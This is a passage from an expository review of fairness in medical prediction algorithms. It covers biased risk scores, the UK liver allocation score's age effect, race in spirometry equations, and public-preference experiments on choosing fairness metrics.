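No patient could have discovered this from their own experience, because a patient might know that the programme had not invited them but not how ill other people with the same score were. Some expert checks would have missed it too. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* that a metric that ignores recorded outcomes might have revealed the problem during development. But the simplest such metric, a test for independence, would have made the algorithm appear to favour Black patients, who made up 12% of the sample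 and 17.7% of those above the cut-off. To find the fault, the auditor would have had to compare Black and white patients who were equally ill.

Obermeyer and colleagues also found that doctors, who could consider patients with lower scores for the programme, corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among people with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and selecting those with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%.

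The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the two teams changed the predicted outcome from cost alone to a combination of cost and health, this excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They kept the same training method and still left race out. The manufacturer and the researchers planned to add better measures of health to a later version.

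### Age and the UK liver score

Patients noticed a fault in the British system for allocating livers. Since March 2018, the National Health Service has used the Transplant Benefit Score to decide who is offered many of the livers from deceased donors. According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, the score uses 21 facts about the recipient and seven about the donor. Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that it combines two statistical models, one of survival on the waiting list and one of survival after a transplant. The patient whose predicted survival would increase most gets the first offer.

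There was a good case for changing to allocation by benefit. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation in which this reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the population the most years of life. One might expect such a score to favour the young, who have more years to gain.

It does the opposite, and Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain why in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* The developers had ready access to only five years of follow-up data, so the score counts only survival gained within five years. Suppose a 35-year-old would live for 3 years without a transplant and 35 with one, and a 65-year-old would live for 1 year without and 13 with. The younger patient would gain 32 years and the older one 12. Within the first five years, however, the younger patient would gain only 2 years and the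 older one 4, so the older patient ranks higher.

In 2024, researchers measured the effect using records of 1,808 patients from Edinburgh's transplant unit, combined with some synthetic data. Patients aged 60 or over and patients aged 25 to 49 had equally severe liver disease by the standard measures, but the median score was 1,317 for the older group and 706 for the younger.

| Median prediction | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
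|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Almost all of the difference comes from predicted survival without a transplant. About 85% of patients survive for five years after a transplant (Narayanan and colleagues), so the five-year limit makes everyone's prospects with a new liver look similar. The score therefore mostly measures how soon a patient would die without a transplant. Some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer before they were ill enough to qualify for a transplant, while many younger patients had to become critically ill first.

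Whether this is unfair depends on the outcome the auditor chooses. After the score came into use, more livers went to older patients, and death rates became more equal across age groups. An auditor could call that fairer when counting deaths on the waiting list, but not when counting the years of life each person loses.

A patient group objected to the five-year limit in 2015, three years before the scheme began. It pointed out that the limit underestimates what younger patients gain, and that these patients would have to compete directly with older adults. The group could see this without data on anyone's score because the fault was in a rule it could read, though it could not have known how large the effect would be. Lay people can therefore sometimes support the claim that a tool treats groups differently, if its makers publish the design and someone studies it closely.

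Another fault was that the score predicted that patients with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than otherwise identical patients without cancer. Narayanan and colleagues report that cancer patients rarely received livers through the score for roughly the first three years. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) used the score's implausible results to argue for more transparency.

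A 2022 revision corrected the bias against cancer patients but kept the five-year limit. In November 2023, the Financial Times reported that a 31-year-old patient had discovered the age effect by trying an online calculator. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, a 2026 paper, still describes the score as part of the national scheme. Narayanan and colleagues suggest collecting longer follow-up data or adjusting the algorithm so that recipients' ages match what society thinks right, though the adjustment would require finding out what society thinks.

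### Sixty-three fairness metrics

Auditors who agree on the outcome still have to choose how to compare groups. Matos and colleagues found 63 fairness metrics in 42 studies relevant to clinical prediction models. Researchers had designed only 19 of the metrics for health care. Forty-eight of the metrics compare how well a tool performs in different groups, and the other 15 compare its predictions without reference to the outcome.

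Only one of the 63 measures clinical utility, which is whether acting on the predictions does more good than harm. It is called subgroup net benefit. With p for the base rate, FNR for the share of cases the tool misses and FPR for the false alarm rate, it is

net benefit = p × (1 − FNR) − w × (1 − p) × FPR.

The weight w is the harm of a false alarm relative to the benefit of finding a case. It is calculated from the lowest risk at which doctors would act. If they would order a biopsy at a risk of 20%, w is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so four needless biopsies offset the benefit of finding one case.

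In the earlier hypothetical example, the tool gave false alarms to 34% of healthy people in group A and 9% in group B. Its net benefit is 0.24 − 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.18 for group A and 0.08 − 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.06 for group B. Group A benefits more because it has three times as many cases to find. A perfect tool would score 0.30 and 0.10, so each group gets 60% of the possible benefit. An auditor who compared false alarm rates would see a large problem that this measure might not show.

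Matos and colleagues recommend subgroup net benefit where there is a clear clinical reason to use it, though it needs more testing. They advise against equalised odds, a popular metric that combines two error rates to test for separation, because the combined figure is hard to interpret. They prefer to see error rates side by side, but treat even these with caution because they depend on the threshold.

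Specialists disagree about whether a tool should perform equally well for every group. Some researchers whom Matos and colleagues cite argue that performance naturally varies between groups, and that a tool should instead meet a minimum standard for everyone. Making the tool worse for the group it serves best would satisfy a demand for equality without helping anyone. A minimum standard avoids this problem, but someone has to decide where to set it.

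Official guidance does not settle the choice. Chakradeo and colleagues say that TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for research on clinical prediction models, now requires reporting on fairness. But Matos and colleagues find such guidelines cautious and unspecific about fairness.

Many of the people who build these tools know little about the debate. Altamirano, Portegies and Ghebreab (2026), in *From Awareness to Action*, surveyed 73 researchers in the Netherlands who work on machine learning in public health. Asked to define algorithmic fairness, 29% described equal treatment, 27% referred to protected characteristics such as race or sex, and 19% referred to fair outcomes. 79% reported little to moderate familiarity with the subject, and few formally assessed the fairness of their models. The sample was small and not random, but the results suggest that people counted as experts differ widely in how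 much they know about fairness.

### Lung function and race

In spirometry, the choice between fairness rules affects who gets a diagnosis and who gets a job. The patient blows as hard as possible into a machine that measures the volume of air. The doctor compares this with the volume expected of a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. The result is usually a z-score, which measures how far the patient's volume is above or below the expected volume.

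Average lung volumes differ between racial groups in the United States, even after adjustment for age, sex and height. Until recently, the standard equations (GLI-2012) set a different expected volume for each of several racial groups. The newer GLI-Global equations use one average for everyone. American and European medical societies now recommend them, partly because the effects of pollution or poverty could count as normal for Black patients under the old equations, which could delay their treatment.

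Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, show that the race-specific and race-averaged equations satisfy different fairness rules. The race-specific equations satisfy independence because they compare Black patients with other Black people, which removes the average difference between groups from the z-scores. Several studies suggest that the race-averaged equations satisfy sufficiency, meaning that a given z-score carries the same risk of death or illness whatever the patient's race. The race-averaged equations leave out the patient's race, but their z-scores contain more information about it because Black patients score lower on average.

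Adibi and Sadatsafavi think sufficiency suits medical care, but employers also use spirometry to decide who is fit for jobs such as firefighting. In hiring, the race-averaged equations could exclude more Black applicants, who score lower on average. In 1978 an American safety standard for cotton dust required a racial adjustment to prevent such discrimination. The two rules conflict, so the choice between them depends on the purpose of the test.

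The race-averaged equations also imply something about the cause of the gap. For a Black patient, Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculate how far the new equation moves the expected volume from the old Black reference value towards the old white one:

implied share = (race-averaged value − Black value) / (white value − Black value).

Suppose the old equations gave an expected volume of 3.0 litres for a Black patient and 3.5 litres for a white patient of the same age, sex and height, and the new equation gives 3.31 litres for both. The new value is 0.31 litres higher for the Black patient, so the implied share of the 0.5-litre gap is 0.31/0.5 = 62%. The new value would be right for the Black patient if harmful social and environmental exposures caused 62% of the gap and differences in healthy lungs caused the rest.

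The figures in litres are invented, but the 62% is Adibi and Sadatsafavi's estimate. They used American health survey data from 2007 to 2012, which included 2,089 Black adults, and looked for the share that best reproduced the z-scores from the new equations. A different way of expressing lung function gave 63%. An earlier study, which both helped write, had estimated that social factors explained 26.3% of the gap. With that share, the expected volume in the example would be 3.13 litres, so the new equation would make some healthy Black patients look ill.

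The comparison does not prove that the new equations are wrong. The 62% figure comes from giving four racial groups equal weight in the average, whatever their exposures, and nobody chose it as an estimate of social harm. The 26.3% figure is also uncertain, because it includes only the exposures recorded in the survey, and a lifetime of polluted air or poor housing is hard to record. Still, anyone who uses the new equations accepts some assumption about the gap, even if they think leaving race out avoids the question.

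An equation can predict death well and still be a poor guide to what a healthy person's lungs should do, so testing the equations against patients' later health does not settle the matter. Adibi and Sadatsafavi tested a deliberately absurd equation that set the same expected lung volume for everyone, regardless of age, sex or height. It predicted deaths within ten years better than either real equation. When comparing a person who died with one who survived, it ranked the two correctly 79% of the time, against 64% for the race-averaged equation and 60% for the race-specific one. This is probably because lung volume falls with age, so a score without an age adjustment also picks out older people.

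Medical societies removed race from equations for kidney function and heart risk, but two societies kept it in calculators for chest surgery and bone fractures because removing it would have reduced accuracy too much for underserved patients. Adibi and Sadatsafavi examined seven policy documents behind such revisions and found that none cited the research on algorithmic fairness or used its terms. The societies chose between fairness rules without naming them, and their choice on spirometry differed from that of many members of the public.

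## Experiments that ask people to choose a fairness rule

The medical societies moved from independence towards sufficiency on spirometry. In an early and much-cited experiment, most members of the public chose as if they wanted prediction tools to satisfy independence, even when the tool predicted cancer. Later experiments had different results, and much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers showed people.

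Researchers mainly either ask respondents to choose between models that each satisfy a different fairness rule or run a discrete choice experiment. In the experiment, they vary features such as a tool's accuracy and the gap in its errors between women and men to estimate how much accuracy people would give up for a smaller gap. Researchers can also infer a rule from fairness ratings, as *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025) does for a kidney tool.

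### Crime and skin cancer

Srivastava and colleagues recruited 100 online workers for a scenario about predicting crime and 100 for one about predicting skin cancer. Each worker saw two algorithms' predictions for ten imaginary people, along with the people's race, gender and actual outcomes, and judged which algorithm was more discriminatory. Workers judged up to 20 pairs of algorithms, and a program chose each pair based on earlier answers. With random pairs, the program would have needed at least 600 to tell which fairness rule a person was following.

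The program considered four rules and counted a match when it was more than 80% sure.

| Rule | Crime | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 80% | 73% |
| Equal accuracy | 0% | 3% |
| Equal miss rates (part of separation) | 4% | 0% |
| Equal share of flags that are wrong (part of sufficiency) | 2% | 0% |
| No clear match | 14% | 24% |

The researchers had predicted that most people would want equal error rates for crime and equal accuracy for medicine, and were wrong about both.

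Workers may have favored independence over the other rules because it is the easiest to check. It only requires comparing the predictions, whereas the other rules also require comparing predictions with outcomes, group by group. A typical comment from someone matched with independence was "It expected only black females to reoffend", which doesn't mention who did reoffend.

The researchers gave 20 more workers per scenario a menu showing the size of the gap under each rule, to make the other rules easier to apply. Independence still matched the choices of 17 of the 20 workers in the crime scenario, but only 9 of the 20 in the skin cancer scenario. Srivastava and colleagues count both results as majorities, though nine is less than half. The drop could be due to chance with so few people, but it makes the 73% result for the medical scenario less secure.

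They also ran a version with 50 workers per scenario in which they removed independence from the program's set of rules. About half the workers then matched none of the remaining rules. In the skin cancer scenario, 28% matched equal accuracy and 18% matched equal false alarm rates. A hospital that could not adopt independence would learn little from these results about what people want instead.

### Intensive care

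Kecki and Said (2024), in *Understanding Fairness in Recommender Systems*, described fairness rules in words and asked people to choose among them. The 131 respondents, three-quarters of them from Sweden, were recruited mostly through social media accounts connected with higher education. In one scenario, an AI system warns that a patient will probably need intensive care within six hours. In the other, it recommends a blood test to patients who may develop a vitamin deficiency. Both scenarios compare high-income and low-income patients.

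For intensive care, the most popular option (34%) was that the same percentage of patients who need a transfer should get one in both groups. Kecki and Said call this equalised odds, a common name for separation, but their wording covers only missed patients, not false alarms. For the vitamin test, the most popular option was equal accuracy (35%).

They conclude that people put accuracy before equality in health. The survey does not support this well. By their own classification, three of the four rules are about accuracy, so people who answered at random would also have seemed to prefer accuracy. The wording may also have influenced answers, since the description of independence said that patients would get transfers "regardless of whether they actually need a transfer or not", which makes the rule sound foolish. A notable number of people chose a fifth option, "I do not understand the options".

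People may want the mistake they fear most to be shared evenly. Haider, Clifton and Yin (2024), in *Do Crowdsourced Fairness Preferences Correlate with Risk Perceptions?*, tested this idea with 213 Americans. Each person considered one of three tools: one that predicts who needs intensive care, one that uses face recognition to control access to medical devices, or one that detects fraudulent rent payments.

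Participants compared charts of how each model treated Caucasians and non-Caucasians. In one example, a model sent 41% of Caucasian and 65% of non-Caucasian patients to intensive care, and 35% of these decisions were wrong in each group. The other model sent 53% of each group, but 24% of these decisions were wrong for Caucasians and 45% for non-Caucasians. Participants were therefore choosing between part of sufficiency (equal error rates among the patients sent to intensive care) and independence (equal shares of patients sent). They then compared the model they preferred with another whose decisions not to send patients to intensive care were wrong at the same rate in both groups.

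Participants understood the risks well. On a scale from 0 to 2, they rated the harm to a patient wrongly left out of intensive care at 1.89 and the harm to a patient wrongly sent there at 1.06. But these ratings had almost no relation to their choices. The correlation between the difference in perceived risk and the choice in the first comparison was 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. Preferences also did not differ significantly between the three scenarios.

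Haider and colleagues suggest that lay people can judge risks from daily life but lack the training to see what a fairness rule implies. The idea they were testing may also have been wrong, because someone who worries about missed patients probably wants fewer of them, and a rule that divides the misses equally does not guarantee that. White participants did choose differently in the two cases, leaning towards equally reliable decisions for intensive care and independence for rent fraud. But the team compared many subgroups, so a few such differences could arise by chance.

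### Four countries

Most of these experiments used small, usually American samples. Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,000 people in each of China, France, Japan and the United States, and analysed the responses of the 1,533 who answered at least half of the comprehension questions correctly. Their scenarios concerned hiring, a student art prize and an award for employees, and none was medical.

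Respondents could choose equal numbers from each group, equal shares of each group (independence), equal chances across groups for the qualified, or equal chances across groups for the qualified and, separately, for the unqualified (separation). The top choice was equal numbers in France and equal chances for the qualified in Japan and the United States. Separation was the top choice in China, though the order there varied with the scenario. Choices differed more by country than by gender or religion.

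Between 30% and 40% of respondents in each country chose the same rule in all three scenarios. About 6% would have done so by picking at random among four rules, which suggests that many respondents had a view they were willing to apply generally.

The reasons for the national differences are unclear. Sasaki and colleagues connect the French result with policies that aim for balanced numbers of men and women, but they also consider that equal numbers may be the easiest rule to understand. Only 241 of the 1,000 French respondents met the comprehension cutoff. The published English questionnaire also mistakenly explains "equal ratio" in the same words as "equal number". If respondents saw that text, some may have confused the two.

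### What people would pay for equality

Discrete choice experiments are common in health research. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews those that deal with AI, many of which concern features other than fairness between groups. For example, *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) examines how people weigh a system's performance against how well its decisions can be explained.

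Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, used the method to measure how much accuracy people would give up for fairness. They asked 1,975 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity, which of two algorithms an organisation should use. The "equal treatment" algorithm ignores group membership and is more accurate overall, but makes more mistakes about one group. The "equal impact" algorithm removes that gap but is less accurate overall.

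Each person made 12 choices, four each about loans, insurance and health care, which gave 23,700 choices in total. The researchers varied seven features at random, including the accuracy lost, the size of the gap, which group was worse off and the severity of the consequences.

| Feature | Level | Equal impact chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost | 5 points | 65% |
| | 10 points | 56% |
| | 20 points | 39% |
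| Extra misclassification of the disadvantaged group | 5% | 47% |
| | 10% | 53% |
| | 20% | 61% |

People's choices in health care were similar to those in the other fields. They chose equal impact in 51.9% of the health care cases and 54.8% of the loan cases, and the features affected their choices in much the same way.

Telling respondents that the loan, insurance or treatment was scarce rather than abundant had no detectable effect on their support for equal impact, which changed by 0.2 percentage points. Paulus and Kent hold that fairness between groups matters most when people compete for something scarce. Either people do not share this view, or one line in a table of seven features was not enough to bring it to mind.

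The gap was also hard to interpret. Participants might read that women were "20% more likely to be misclassified than men". If the algorithm misclassifies 10% of men, this could mean that it misclassifies 12% of women or 30%. Mourali and colleagues recognised that such percentages might confuse people and ran a second experiment that used counts and covered only bank loans. Its 594 participants read, for example, that the equal treatment algorithm wrongly refused 5 of every 100 qualified men and 25 of every 100 qualified women, while the equal impact algorithm wrongly refused 15 of every 100 in both groups.

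The probability of choosing equal impact was 83% when it reduced accuracy by 2 points, 68% at 5 points, 38% at 10 and 15% at 15. The researchers left out the choices at 20 points because a misprint had given one refusal rate as 917%. Support also rose with the size of the gap, from 29% at 4 points to 50% at 10 and 73% at 20.

### Reading a trade-off from the weights

To separate these two influences, researchers commonly use a logit model. It gives each option an appeal V, which is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights:

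V = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here x₁ might be the accuracy lost and x₂ the size of the gap removed. The probability that someone chooses option A over option B depends on the difference in appeal:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V_A − V_B))).

If two options are equally appealing, the probability of choosing either one is 50%. If their appeal differs by 1, the probability of choosing the more appealing option is 73%, and if it differs by 2, the probability is 88%. A computer finds the weights that make the predicted probabilities best fit people's actual choices. Srivastava and colleagues used the same formula to work out which rule each worker was following. They assumed that a worker who cares about independence will probably, but not always, call the algorithm with more unequal predictions discriminatory.

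In the loan experiment, raising the accuracy cost from 5 to 10 points changed the appeal of equal impact by −1.25. Widening the gap that it would remove from 10 to 20 points changed its appeal by +0.99. The effects on a typical respondent are as follows:

| Accuracy lost | Gap removed | Difference in appeal | Probability of choosing equal impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 10 points | 0.73 | 67% |
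| 10 points | 10 points | 0.73 − 1.25 = −0.52 | 37% |
| 10 points | 20 points | −0.52 + 0.99 = 0.47 | 62% |

Each point of accuracy is worth 1.25/5 = 0.25, so respondents would give up about 4 points of accuracy (0.99/0.25) to narrow the gap by 10 points.

The weights do not show a threshold in the gap beyond which support for the more accurate algorithm drops sharply, although Mourali and colleagues suggest that such thresholds exist. Each extra point of gap had a weight of about 0.15 between 4 and 10 points and about 0.10 between 10 and 20, so an extra point mattered more when the gap was small. The weight of a point of accuracy stayed close to 0.25 throughout.

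The model also assumes that the values of features add up, so a point of accuracy is worth the same however large the gap is. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) uses a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to argue that any trade-off between accuracy and fairness must have this additive form. Respondents' actual choices may not fit it. When Mourali and colleagues let the value of accuracy vary with the gap, the model fitted significantly better, but they kept the simpler model because only one of the six extra terms was significant.

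### Disagreement behind the average

Preferences vary a great deal between respondents. A typical respondent chooses an algorithm 37% of the time when it lowers accuracy by 10 points and removes a gap of 10 points. By the model's estimate, someone one standard deviation more favourable to equal impact would choose it 87% of the time, and someone one standard deviation less favourable would choose it 5% of the time.

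Much of this variation is political. In the larger experiment, the probability of choosing equal impact was 66% for Democrats, 54% for independents and 33% for Republicans. It was also higher for women than for men (62% versus 49%) and for Black than for white respondents (66% versus 54%). Republicans were indifferent between the algorithms when equality reduced accuracy by only 5 points, and preferred equal treatment at every other level of every feature.

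Srivastava and colleagues had found no such divide. In their crime scenario, independence matched the choices of 80% of liberals and 74% of conservatives. However, they had only about 20 conservatives. Their algorithms were also equally accurate, and people who disagree about how much accuracy to give up for equality may still agree to choose equality when they lose no accuracy.

*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern among 1,193 people who judged algorithms for hiring and bail. People of all political views approved of algorithms that ignored group membership and condemned those that favoured historically privileged groups, but they disagreed about algorithms that favoured marginalised groups. For hiring, liberals rated these as highly as the neutral ones, while conservatives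 rated them as badly as the discriminatory ones. Lima and colleagues attribute this disagreement partly to differing views on who is marginalised. Patients' answers to a hospital survey about equal impact would therefore partly reflect their politics.

### Infra-marginality

A gap between groups can arise even when a tool applies the same standard to everyone, yet all these experiments treat a gap as something to remove. Suppose a tool estimates each patient's risk correctly and flags everyone with a risk of at least 20%. In each of two groups of 1,000 patients, some have a risk of 50% and the rest have a risk of 10%.

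| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 50% risk, all flagged | 500 | 100 |
| Patients at 10% risk, none flagged | 500 | 900 |
| False alarms | 250 | 50 |
| Missed cases | 50 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 700/1,000 = 70% | 860/1,000 = 86% |
| False alarm rate among the healthy | 250/700 = 36% | 50/860 = 6% |

The tool treats patients with the same risk identically, whatever their group, but its accuracy and false alarm rate differ between the groups. This problem is called infra-marginality. A marginal patient has a risk right at the cut-off. Error rates also depend on infra-marginal patients, whose risk is far from the cut-off, and the groups have different numbers of them. Without better information about group A, the hospital could equalise accuracy only by making the tool worse for group B.

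Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, examined whether people make allowance for this. Participants considered a hospital's cancer prediction system for two groups called Race A and Race B. A typical question said that a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate, that a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate, and that there were three times as much data for Race A. Participants then rated the fairness of three possible final systems from 1 to 7:

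- 88% accurate for both races
- 83% accurate for both races
- 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B

The 28 questions combined each of seven statements about the separate models' accuracy with each of four about the amount of data. When the separate models were equally accurate, or the question included no accuracy figures for them, participants thought it fairest to treat both races the same. When the separate models differed in accuracy by 10 points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the difference. They rated it significantly higher than the system set at the average accuracy. The evidence that they also preferred it to the system that raised both races to the higher accuracy was somewhat weaker.

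That last comparison is odd, because 88% for both races would help Race B without hurting Race A. Tong and colleagues think participants judged the final system by how far it departed from the separate accuracies. Some may also have doubted that the hospital could reach 88% for Race B.

Participants were less tolerant of a difference in prediction quality that might come from unequal amounts of data. When the race with better predictions had 3 or 20 times as much data, none of the three systems stood out clearly as the fairest. When that race had less data, participants more clearly preferred to keep the difference, presumably because they thought cancer was harder to predict in the other race.

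The experiment does not quite test infra-marginality as the table illustrates it. Tong and colleagues never told participants how common cancer was in each race, because they thought base rates would confuse people. Unequal base rates can make accuracy unequal, but so can poor measurement or missing data, and participants had to guess the cause. The claim that participants accepted legitimate differences therefore assumes they knew the differences were legitimate.

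The participants were also unrepresentative of the public. Tong and colleagues recruited them through a university's electrical engineering and computer science department, graduate dormitories and data science groups on LinkedIn. Of the 380 people who began the survey, 85 finished it and met the quality checks, and 52 of those 85 rated their own knowledge of machine learning at 5 or more out of 7. It is unclear whether people without this background would reason the same way about training data.

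### Why the preferred rule changes

| Experiment | Scenario | Independence offered? | Accuracy cost of equality | What people favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Crime, skin cancer | Yes | None | Independence |
| Kecki and Said | Intensive care, vitamin test | Yes | Described in words | Equal detection; equal accuracy |
| Haider and colleagues | Intensive care, device access, rent fraud | Yes | Not stated | No clear favourite |
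| Sasaki and colleagues | Hiring, art prize, employee award | Yes | Not stated | Varied by country |
| Mourali and colleagues | Loans, insurance, health care | No | 2 to 20 points | Equal impact if cheap |
| Tong and colleagues | Cancer | No | Varied | Unequal accuracy if the groups differed |

People can choose only from the options researchers offer. Haider and colleagues left out separation, so their respondents could not choose equal false alarm rates. They also summarise an earlier experiment on bail that did offer this option, and its respondents sided with ProPublica's objection to COMPAS. Mourali and colleagues offered no form of independence, so a vote for equal impact is a vote against unequal mistakes and does not show whether people want equal shares of each group flagged. Opinion can be divided when people have more options. *EARN Fairness* (2024) gave 18 lay people a wide range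 of measures, and they reached no consensus. Six chose counterfactual fairness, which roughly means that a person's result would be the same if they belonged to another group. The two measures closest to separation were chosen by one person each.

People's choices also depend on what they know about how the groups differ. They favor independence most when they attend only to the predictions, as many of Srivastava and colleagues' workers seem to have done. Independence is harder to defend to someone who knows that one group has three times as many cases. None of the medical experiments gave participants each group's base rate, although Srivastava and colleagues' workers could have counted the actual cases among the ten people they were shown. We therefore can't infer from the skin cancer result whether people would still want independence after learning that one group is at much higher risk.

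The stakes affect people's choices less consistently. In a separate survey, Srivastava and colleagues asked people to choose among three algorithms. The most accurate was right for 99% of men and 89% of women, and the most equal was right for 86% of each. More people chose the most accurate one for skin cancer than for flu. Mourali and colleagues found a small effect in the opposite direction. Severe consequences raised support for equal impact by three percentage points.

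The two studies offered different trade-offs, which may explain why their results differed. In the skin cancer survey, the equal algorithm was worse for both women and men. In the loan experiment, equality reduced refusals of qualified women from 25 to 15 in 100. A person could reject equality in the first case and accept it in the second without being inconsistent, whatever the stakes.

For the same reason, the trade-off of losing 4 points of accuracy to narrow the gap by 10 points should not be applied to medicine. If there are equally many qualified men and women, both loan algorithms wrongly refuse the same total number of people. The lost accuracy must then come from lending to people who will not repay, and the questionnaire stated that accuracy raises the bank's profits. Respondents were therefore mostly giving up bank profits, whereas in a hospital the extra mistakes would affect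 patients.

The only strictly medical evidence comes from the skin cancer, intensive care, vitamin and cancer prediction scenarios and the health care third of Mourali and colleagues' larger experiment, all of which were imaginary. *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a discrete choice experiment with Australian women, warns that stated preferences may differ from true ones when patients are unlikely to face the choice. People who choose a rule for imaginary patients also have nothing to lose from it, unlike someone waiting for a kidney.

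## Surveys that ask the public to rate a kidney-offer tool

Researchers led from Missouri University of Science and Technology asked the public about two real tools meant to help American surgeons decide whether to accept a donor kidney. *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement* (Telukunta, Rao and colleagues, 2024) covers a tool that predicts whether a kidney will go to a given patient. *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models*, released by an overlapping team in 2025, covers a tool that the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) introduced nationally in January 2023. Participants looked at records of past kidney offers and rated how fair the tool was. The researchers then tried to infer from the ratings which fairness rules people cared about.

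### Two tools for one decision

When a donor dies, the organ network ranks the matching patients and informs their transplant centres. The kidney goes to the highest-ranked patient whose centre accepts it. A surgeon may decline a mediocre kidney in the hope of a better one, but the patient may die waiting. Telukunta and Nadendla (2023), in *Towards Inclusive Fairness Evaluation via Eliciting Disagreement Feedback from Non-Expert Stakeholders*, report that 20% of kidneys went unused in 2019. They suggest that many surgeons are too optimistic about how soon a better kidney will arrive, and that centres tend to refuse kidneys that other centres have already refused.

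The tool in the 2024 study estimates how likely a kidney offer is to be accepted for each donor and patient. It uses medical details, age, race and sex, and its developers trained it on offers from 2014 to 2018. It was right for 96% of test cases. That figure means little without the share of test cases that were acceptances, because one donor can match thousands of patients and at most two of them get a kidney. For such a donor, a tool that always predicted refusal would be right more than 99% of the time.

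For a patient whose surgeon declines the current offer, the UNOS tool predicts the number of months until the next offer of a good kidney and the patient's chance of dying before that offer comes. A good kidney is one that scores below 30 on a quality scale from 0 (best) to 100 (worst). Age is the only demographic fact among the ten inputs to the prediction of death. In a 2022 pilot at 15 transplant programmes, the acceptance rate rose from 16.8% to 19.7%. One of the four people who wrote the 2025 paper works for UNOS, so the study is not an independent assessment.

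The UNOS tool mostly informs what Paulus and Kent call a non-polar decision, because surgeon and patient both want accurate predictions. It does not decide who gets the kidney. If it predicted the same short wait for a 78-year-old as for a 24-year-old, the surgeon might turn down a kidney that the older patient badly needed. But the survey showed participants ten patients and one or two successful transplants, which looks like a competition for kidneys.

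### What participants saw

Each participant worked through ten tables, each describing one deceased donor and ten matching patients, for a total of 100 patients. At least one patient in each table had received a kidney. The researchers drew the cases from national transplant records. In the 2025 study, 25% of the patients were Black, 38% were women and half were over 50.

The papers print an example that uses the same ten patients for both tools. The 2024 paper describes these patients as fake. The acceptance figures below come from an earlier draft by Telukunta and colleagues, and the last two columns come from the 2025 paper. The survival score runs from 0 (long life expectancy after a transplant) to 100 (short).

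| Patient | Survival score | Distance from centre | Predicted acceptance | Predicted wait for next offer | Risk of death before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man, 24 | 8 | 10 miles | 59% | 6 months | 1% |
| Black woman, 53 | 21 | 220 miles | 81% | 10 months | 2% |
| Black man, 78 | 97 | 178 miles | 49% | 19 months | 35% |
| White man, 78 | 91 | 230 miles | 97% | 25 months | 23% |
| White man, 68 | 65 | 92 miles | 54% | 20 months | 16% |
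| White woman, 72 | 64 | 214 miles | 78% | 21 months | 18% |
| White man, 72 | 72 | 75 miles | 78% | 32 months | 23% |
| White man, 76 | 66 | 10 miles | 78% | 32 months | 23% |
| White man, 78 | 70 | 10 miles | 78% | 33 months | 19% |
| Multiracial woman, 43 | 22 | 209 miles | 59% | 6 months | 2% |

Participants also saw who got the kidney, which was the 43-year-old woman in the 2024 example and the 72-year-old woman in the 2025 example. They then rated how fairly the tool treated older and younger patients, women and men, and Black patients and everyone else, on a scale from 1 (completely unfair) to 7 (completely fair).

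It is hard to see how anyone could answer the question about race from this table, because its two Black patients, whose risks of death are 2% and 35%, also differ in age, sex and health. A participant might reasonably compare the 78-year-old Black man with the white men of the same age, but they also differ in survival score and distance.

The researchers recruited 85 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. Participants took 20 minutes on average and were paid $11.58 an hour. About 65% were under 40 and only 6% were over 60, compared with 22% of Americans. They were also better educated than the population, and only 3.4% were Hispanic (18% nationally). The researchers did not specifically recruit people waiting for a kidney.

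Both papers report these same figures, to the decimal, and date the survey to December 2023. The 2024 paper excludes ten people for technical problems or failed attention checks, leaving 75. The 2025 paper excludes two, leaving 83, but later gives the number as 75. The two papers may therefore describe one group of people who rated both tools. If so, the second study does not confirm the first with a new sample.

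### From ratings to hidden weights

Nobody in either survey saw a fairness rule. The researchers assume that each person, perhaps subconsciously, judges the tool by several rules at once and cares about some more than others. In the 2024 version, the person's overall judgement is

ψ = β₁φ₁ + β₂φ₂ + … + β₆φ₆.

Each φ is the difference between two groups under one rule, such as the accuracy for men minus the accuracy for women. Each β is the weight the person gives that rule, and the weights add up to 1. A total of 0 means the tool is fair, and a total of 1 or −1 means it is as unfair as possible.

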